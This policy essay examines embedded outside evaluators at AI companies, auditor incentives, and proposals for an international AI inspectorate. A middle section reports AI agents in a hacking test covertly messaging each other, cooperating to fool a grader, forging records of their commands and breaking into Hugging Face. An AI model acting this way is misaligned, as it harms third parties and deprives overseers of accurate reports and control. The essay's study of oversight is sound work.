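Until recently, outside testers mostly saw models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside testers examined whether the model could deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late. A company's staff may use a model long before its release, and the model could do serious harm in that time. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its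 models and what it does when something goes wrong, which testers cannot learn by testing the model alone.

In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, began to inspect AI companies more closely. METR (2026) reviewed part of a report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on the risk of its models automating research and development. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models write out as they work.

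On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such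 details when an assessment requires them.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR is supposed to see the sensitive material and publish its conclusions. Coe and Vaynman hoped a third party could filter information in this way, but here the third party stands between a company and the public.

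Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing what it covered. METR takes no money from AI companies. Its funding comes from individual and foundation donations and from public funds, including some from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. However, Anthropic chose METR, and METR has no legal right to stay.

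AI companies and evaluators bargained over the publication terms. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before.

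Anthropic is now developing three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators do or see | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, including METR | Employee-like access | Much the same as the second level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period is understandable when a new evaluator might leak secrets by accident. But an evaluator that hopes for better terms has a reason to avoid annoying the company, and readers cannot see the reports that Anthropic declines to approve.

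### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two groups that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. It gives each group the access it thinks the assessment needs, which can include unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised.

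Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model planned it, monitors could detect the plan in its reasoning.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this method of verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Much like a state's declaration in arms control, the claims give assessors something definite to test. But Apollo faces the same problem that inspectors had in Iraq. It can disprove the third claim with a single example, but it would have to search nearly all of OpenAI's internal use to confirm it. The assessment may also miss dangers that OpenAI's claims don't cover.

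OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's two reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not redact information simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication.

The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI will not confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose that refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken gossip, but employees are most useful to an inspector when they know something that isn't in the records.

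### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings from six days on OpenAI's premises.

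The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, or "flag", but this was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

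Within hours the agents worked out how to generate flags. They could have submitted them and passed, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their records to see how they had obtained them, so hundreds of agents cooperated on ways to fool the grader. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The investigators could establish this because they read the agents' messages alongside their private reasoning. They also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough records. OpenAI first provided about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of them duplicates. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their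 records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

Even so, the evidence had unusual weaknesses. At least 96 of the records contained false entries, because agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command while running another. The false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries. They also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and closed it to its own researchers too.

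The investigators also had far too much to read. Many records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, the 1,300 records would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although this OpenAI model had also supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

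OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent a repeat. They could give the public a credible account of what the agents did and why, but could not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

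OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had marked it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping that pledge. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

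- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the accord.

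The government has set no penalty for a company that misses these dates. Each company picks its own auditor, and members of its own board review compliance. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A company could therefore meet the December deadline with an auditor who sees much less than METR does at Anthropic and needs permission to publish.

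The schedule may still have some effect, because it gives journalists, investors and members of Congress a specific date on which to check a general promise. A company that has hired nobody by then will have to explain why. This pressure does more to get auditors hired than to improve the quality of their audits.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models, and Anthropic names them among its outside evaluators. Taxpayers pay their staff, so they do not lose a fee if they report problems to a company. Governments can also bring in specialists with security clearances to judge, for example, whether a model's advice on weapons is accurate.

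Their access still depends on politics. During 2026 the United States blocked early access for the British institute, and lifted the block only in October. The institute's testers had the expertise and an existing relationship with Anthropic, but neither got them early access while the United States objected. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that the White House had also opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

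Insurance Journal adds that wider government testing in the United States could lead to new enforcement of existing laws. This would give the tests more force, but companies that now volunteer their models might become more cautious if the results could be used in court. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem in principle by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a company that refuses.

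### When the company pays its auditor

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture does not seem to meet that standard. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither is available yet.

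Payment from the company can influence even an auditor that is not corrupt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contract is worth $100 million to an auditor and that a harsh report would bring a 30 per cent chance of losing it. An honest but harsh report then costs the auditor $30 million on average. If being exposed as lenient would cost it $200 million, leniency is financially worse only when the chance of exposure is above 15 per cent. The chance may well be lower where the company controls both the evidence and the right to publish it.

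Economists have tested the effects of changing these incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors, who reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories, starting in 2009. About half kept the usual system. The others received an auditor chosen at random, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that another team might repeat the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

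Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new arrangements made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories audited this way also reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the result does not show how much the central fund would achieve without the repeat measurements.

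In an AI version, companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside body would assign the evaluators and pay them from it. The repeat checks used in Gujarat would be harder to copy, because tests of AI models have no agreed measure like smoke readings. But a second team could check whether the first had received complete records, or repeat a test on the same version of the model.

Financial auditing provides an example of a less drastic reform. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal that also destroyed Andersen. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits.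 Supporters of company-paid AI evaluators can cite this as a workable compromise, but it relies on accounting rules, legal duties and a supervisor with power to punish, none of which yet exists for AI evaluators.

### Access by invitation and a small pool of experts

METR avoids the problem of fees but still needs access. Its investigators wrote that while working on the Hugging Face report, they were aware that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, and it describes the pressure that Sanchez and Urpelainen's model predicts for a monitor who values continued cooperation. A donor-funded evaluator may feel this pressure more strongly than a consulting firm with other clients, because the evaluator can't do its work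 without access to frontier models.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. The best counterargument is that expelling METR would damage an AI company's reputation, because everyone would know about it and suspect the worst. That helps protect evaluators from open expulsion, but it does less to stop a company from gradually reducing what they can see.

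The small number of inspectors is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and that large banks get teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. Six people can still find important faults. METR reports that one of its employees found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. But a team of that size cannot check everything, so its failure to find a problem is much less informative than finding one.

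The people who can do this work often come from the companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees know where problems are likely to be, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company later may hesitate to embarrass it. The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

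Such restrictions increase the number of evaluators needed, and evaluators are scarce. Placing six at each of the six companies in the White House talks would take 36 people. If each served for two years and then had to wait a year before entering another company, it would take 54. Sarbanes–Oxley imposes a similar one-year wait before members of an audit team can take certain senior finance jobs at the company they audited, but accounting has far more qualified people to replace them. The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest could train many more AI evaluators, though at first many of them would work for a firm that Anthropic pays.

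## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate

An international inspectorate would get its access from governments, so a company could not ask it to leave, whereas METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. In 2023 many people called for an "IAEA for AI", but within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single global body had faded. Several new designs for an inspectorate have appeared since 2025.

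### Five proposals

The proposal with the most political support is also the least specific. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued an appeal for human control of frontier AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to accept independent evaluation and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of ability.

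The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the appeal. By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed it. The appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews reports. According to DCNews, Stubb would also prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but told Politico that the form should stay open so that nobody rejects it just because of the UN connection.

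Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an international watchdog in July. The Los Angeles Times article *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* reports that it would consist of independent technical experts, and that leading AI companies would fund it and submit new models for up to 30 days of review before release. The watchdog is modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Sam Altman called the plan "thoughtful".

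Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose a new treaty organisation, modelled on the OPCW, with three layers. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, plus any readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites regularly, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked. Certain anomalies in computing would also automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not address whether the United States and China would agree to the treaty.

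The strictest design is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research on better training methods. Any set of chips with more combined power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A technical body would carry out the checks under a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The two countries would also keep monitoring each other with their own satellites and intelligence.

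Robert Trager, who worked on the 2025 Oxford report on verifying AI agreements, has since argued in Foreign Affairs for a body without inspectors (Trager, 2026). It would write safety standards for governments to put into their own law, certify the countries that met them, and name those that did not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries.

| Proposal | Who inspects | Who governs | What starts an inspection | What follows a finding |
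|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian–Finnish appeal | Undecided | Perhaps the UN | Undecided | Undecided |
| Hassabis's watchdog | Independent experts | Independent experts, with company money | A planned release | Possibly a coordinated slowdown |
| Uppsala organisation | Its own staff | Presumably member states, as at the OPCW | An anomaly, a request or a schedule | Undecided |
| Superintelligence treaty | A technical body, beside American and Chinese intelligence | The United States and China, each with a veto | Constant access to declared chips, and challenge inspections that the council approves | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
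| Trager's standards body | National regulators | Participating states | No international inspections | Public listing and limits on trade |

### Who could start or block an inspection

The Uppsala plan has an automatic trigger because the OPCW's challenge inspection has never been used. If an alarm starts the inspection, no government has to accuse a great power or its ally. But governments would argue about how sensitive the alarm should be. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network checks 1,000 large data centres every week and that each alarm occupies five inspectors for two weeks. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, there will be 52 a year, which an agency with 100 inspectors could manage. If one check in 100 does, there will be 520, enough to occupy all 100 inspectors all year. A government that wanted fewer visits could cite the inspectors' workload to ask for a less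 sensitive alarm.

Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the council would have to approve challenge inspections by consensus. The third article, as it stands, would therefore let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. The OPCW's council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

The veto would do little harm at declared sites, where inspectors would already have continuing access to the chips. It would matter most when one power suspected the other of running a hidden data centre. The common body would then be better at checking other countries than at checking the two that governed it, and those two would have to rely on their own intelligence to check each other. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects who has power over AI and that rules are easier to change when fewer governments have to agree.

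Under Hassabis's plan, a company's decision to release a model triggers a review. Reviewers therefore know when to act, and nobody has to accuse the company first. However, a company might never have to submit a model that it kept for its own use.

### What could follow a finding

FINRA can fine or expel stockbrokers because American law requires most of them to belong to it. An international version for AI would need similar laws in every country with a frontier company. Congress had passed no major AI law when Hassabis published the plan. One AI leader, quoted anonymously in the Los Angeles Times, said that agreement within the industry would not be enough.

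Trager would use trade instead. His main example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether a country's laws and regulators are stopping money laundering, without inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks tend to avoid listed countries because they fear large fines and losing access to dollars. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Fortune (2026) also prefers this comparison to the nuclear one, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world.

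In Trager's version, the Netherlands could refuse to sell chipmaking machines to a listed country, and South Korea could refuse to sell it memory chips. This would work best against countries that depend on others for chips and have little means of retaliating. The Financial Action Task Force has never listed the United States or China, and Taiwan is unlikely to stop making chips for American companies if a standards body disapproves of American law.

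The body could also check laws more easily than behaviour. Anyone can read a law that requires companies to report incidents, but reading it does not reveal whether a company has concealed one. Trager suggests collecting data from the firms that supply computing power and having developers share information directly. Those arrangements would bring back some of the worries about secrecy that a body without inspectors is supposed to avoid.

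Middle-sized powers might put pressure on companies without waiting for the United States or China. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, which suggests that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with the European Union, make access to their markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. Companies that wanted to sell there would then have a commercial reason to admit evaluators. These conditions would not affect a government's secret military project, because it has no products to sell.

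The superintelligence treaty goes furthest on enforcement. Its members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then disrupt a project they thought was heading towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues include a dispute process to avoid unnecessary disruption. Even so, a government that expected an attack to follow a bad inspection report would have the same reason as Iran to hide the location of its equipment.

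### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The White House gave no starting date for the channel. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other.

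The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. He thinks one likely incident is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

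On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both sides also expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) quotes his warning that they should have no illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

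The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, and that Washington has not said whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

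*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the November understanding. Verification would be difficult because the evidence would mostly be an army's own records of who approved what. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November, but *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (WGCU, 2026) reports that he gave no details. None of the published terms gives a third party a role.

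### Why each government is reluctant

Trump's main stated reason is America's lead over China, which in September he put at a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, adding that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Earlier that month he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as quoted in *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI* (Lagardien, 2026).

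Trump's refusal to open up resembles the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, since Chinese inspectors might learn more in American laboratories than Americans would learn in Chinese ones. A discreet third party could reduce that risk, particularly if it only counted chips. But it could not address his refusal to slow down, because that is an objection to the limits themselves.

The Chinese government has said less about why it might refuse. According to Lagardien, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Trump's remark about guardrails by saying that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. In July China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* puts the organization's membership at 38 and describes its aim as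 helping developing countries to adopt AI. Beijing thus publicly supports international governance, but it may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

China has practical reasons to hesitate. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up. A freeze would take away that chance. The United States also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Inspectors who counted every chip in China could show Washington how well those restrictions were working and which chips had entered the country despite them.

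Lee, a former president of the South Korean science university KAIST, is more hopeful in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*. Lee argues that Beijing cares about social stability as much as about catching up, and would have strong reasons to control an AI that hacked state institutions. China has already issued a third version of its AI safety framework. But a government can impose such controls on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors, so this is better evidence that China would regulate AI domestically than that it would accept an international inspectorate.

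On present evidence, neither government would accept the superintelligence treaty or the Uppsala organisation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The body Trager proposes is more likely to be accepted because it would not require inspections, and he expects both countries to join if their trading partners do. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

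### Objections to the IAEA as a model

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, likes the idea of an IAEA for AI but doubts that it would prevent a crisis. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he observes that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but the country was bombed anyway. The agency had access and credibility, but it could not settle what to do about a government whose interests clashed with those of its neighbours.

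Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. AI inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand. They would also struggle to learn whether a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up research.

The time available to respond could also be much shorter for AI. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a nuclear weapon. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours or even seconds, though he says nobody knows. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at full speed could pass the ceiling in the superintelligence treaty in less than three hours. A challenge inspection team that took days to arrive would be too late, so inspectors would have to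 be on site already or have equipment there that could raise the alarm at once.

Recruiting those inspectors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At $1 million each, 100 engineers would cost $100 million a year. Governments could afford that, since it is a quarter of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend each year on evaluation, but they might not want to pay inspectors more than the head of the agency. Borrowing staff from companies or governments would be cheaper, but it could damage the inspectorate's reputation, as it did UNSCOM's.

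The rules would also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons have changed so little since 1997 that the OPCW still mostly uses its procedures from that year. Trager replies that an organisation can move fast when its members want it to, and cites the Financial Action Task Force, which adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But nearly all its members agreed on that threat. With AI, American and Chinese officials would have to agree on a new limit while their companies were competing to exceed the existing one.

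### Who might capture the inspectorate

Companies could gain influence over an inspectorate through money, staff or expertise. Lee suspects that some calls for restraint come partly from market leaders who want to protect their position, since strict rules are harder on companies trying to catch up. Hassabis's plan is open to this suspicion because the leading companies would fund the body that reviewed their models and those of smaller rivals. A central fund like the one in the Gujarat pollution experiment would make industry money less of a problem.

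Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the Norwegian–Finnish appeal addresses the wrong problem. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that society is losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. A global agreement would take years, while the European Union and the United States could already prosecute companies under existing laws, including those against hacking. Governments could do both, but designing a future agency gives them an excuse not to enforce the law now.

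Great powers could also capture an inspectorate. The superintelligence treaty's council could admit more members, but the United States and China would decide whom to admit. Other countries would have to give up large training runs and report their chips to a body they did not control. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that if the two powers treat AI mainly as a race, countries outside it could lose influence over the rules. Giving every country an equal vote would address that concern, but would probably drive away the two governments whose data centres matter most.

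### Automated auditors and a gradual start

Brundage proposes using AI for the inspections to address the problem of speed. He argues that as models become more dangerous, they should also become more capable auditors, which could read records continuously and follow details that a small human staff would miss. An agency would also need fewer highly paid engineers. He does not claim to know which risks AI auditors could cover.

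Automated inspection would still require trust. METR relied on an OpenAI model to read the records of OpenAI's agents, and could not rule out that the model had lied. China and the United States would have similar doubts about each other's AI auditors. Each government might instead supply its own model to examine the same records inside a sealed facility, and human inspectors could investigate where their findings differed. This would protect better against bias in one model than against a fault shared by both.

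Other proponents want to start small. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political will grew, much as nuclear inspection developed. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first step was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks of advanced AI.

A third party could take on a narrow task in the incident channel, although neither government has suggested involving one. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A small neutral staff could receive a full report from each side, pass on only what the other needed to protect itself, and record which promises to share information each side had kept. The staff would need no access to data centres, and both countries could stop using them if they leaked information.

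A gradual start would be riskier for an AI inspectorate than it was for the IAEA, whose Additional Protocol came 27 years after the NPT took effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which their treaty would require any monitoring.
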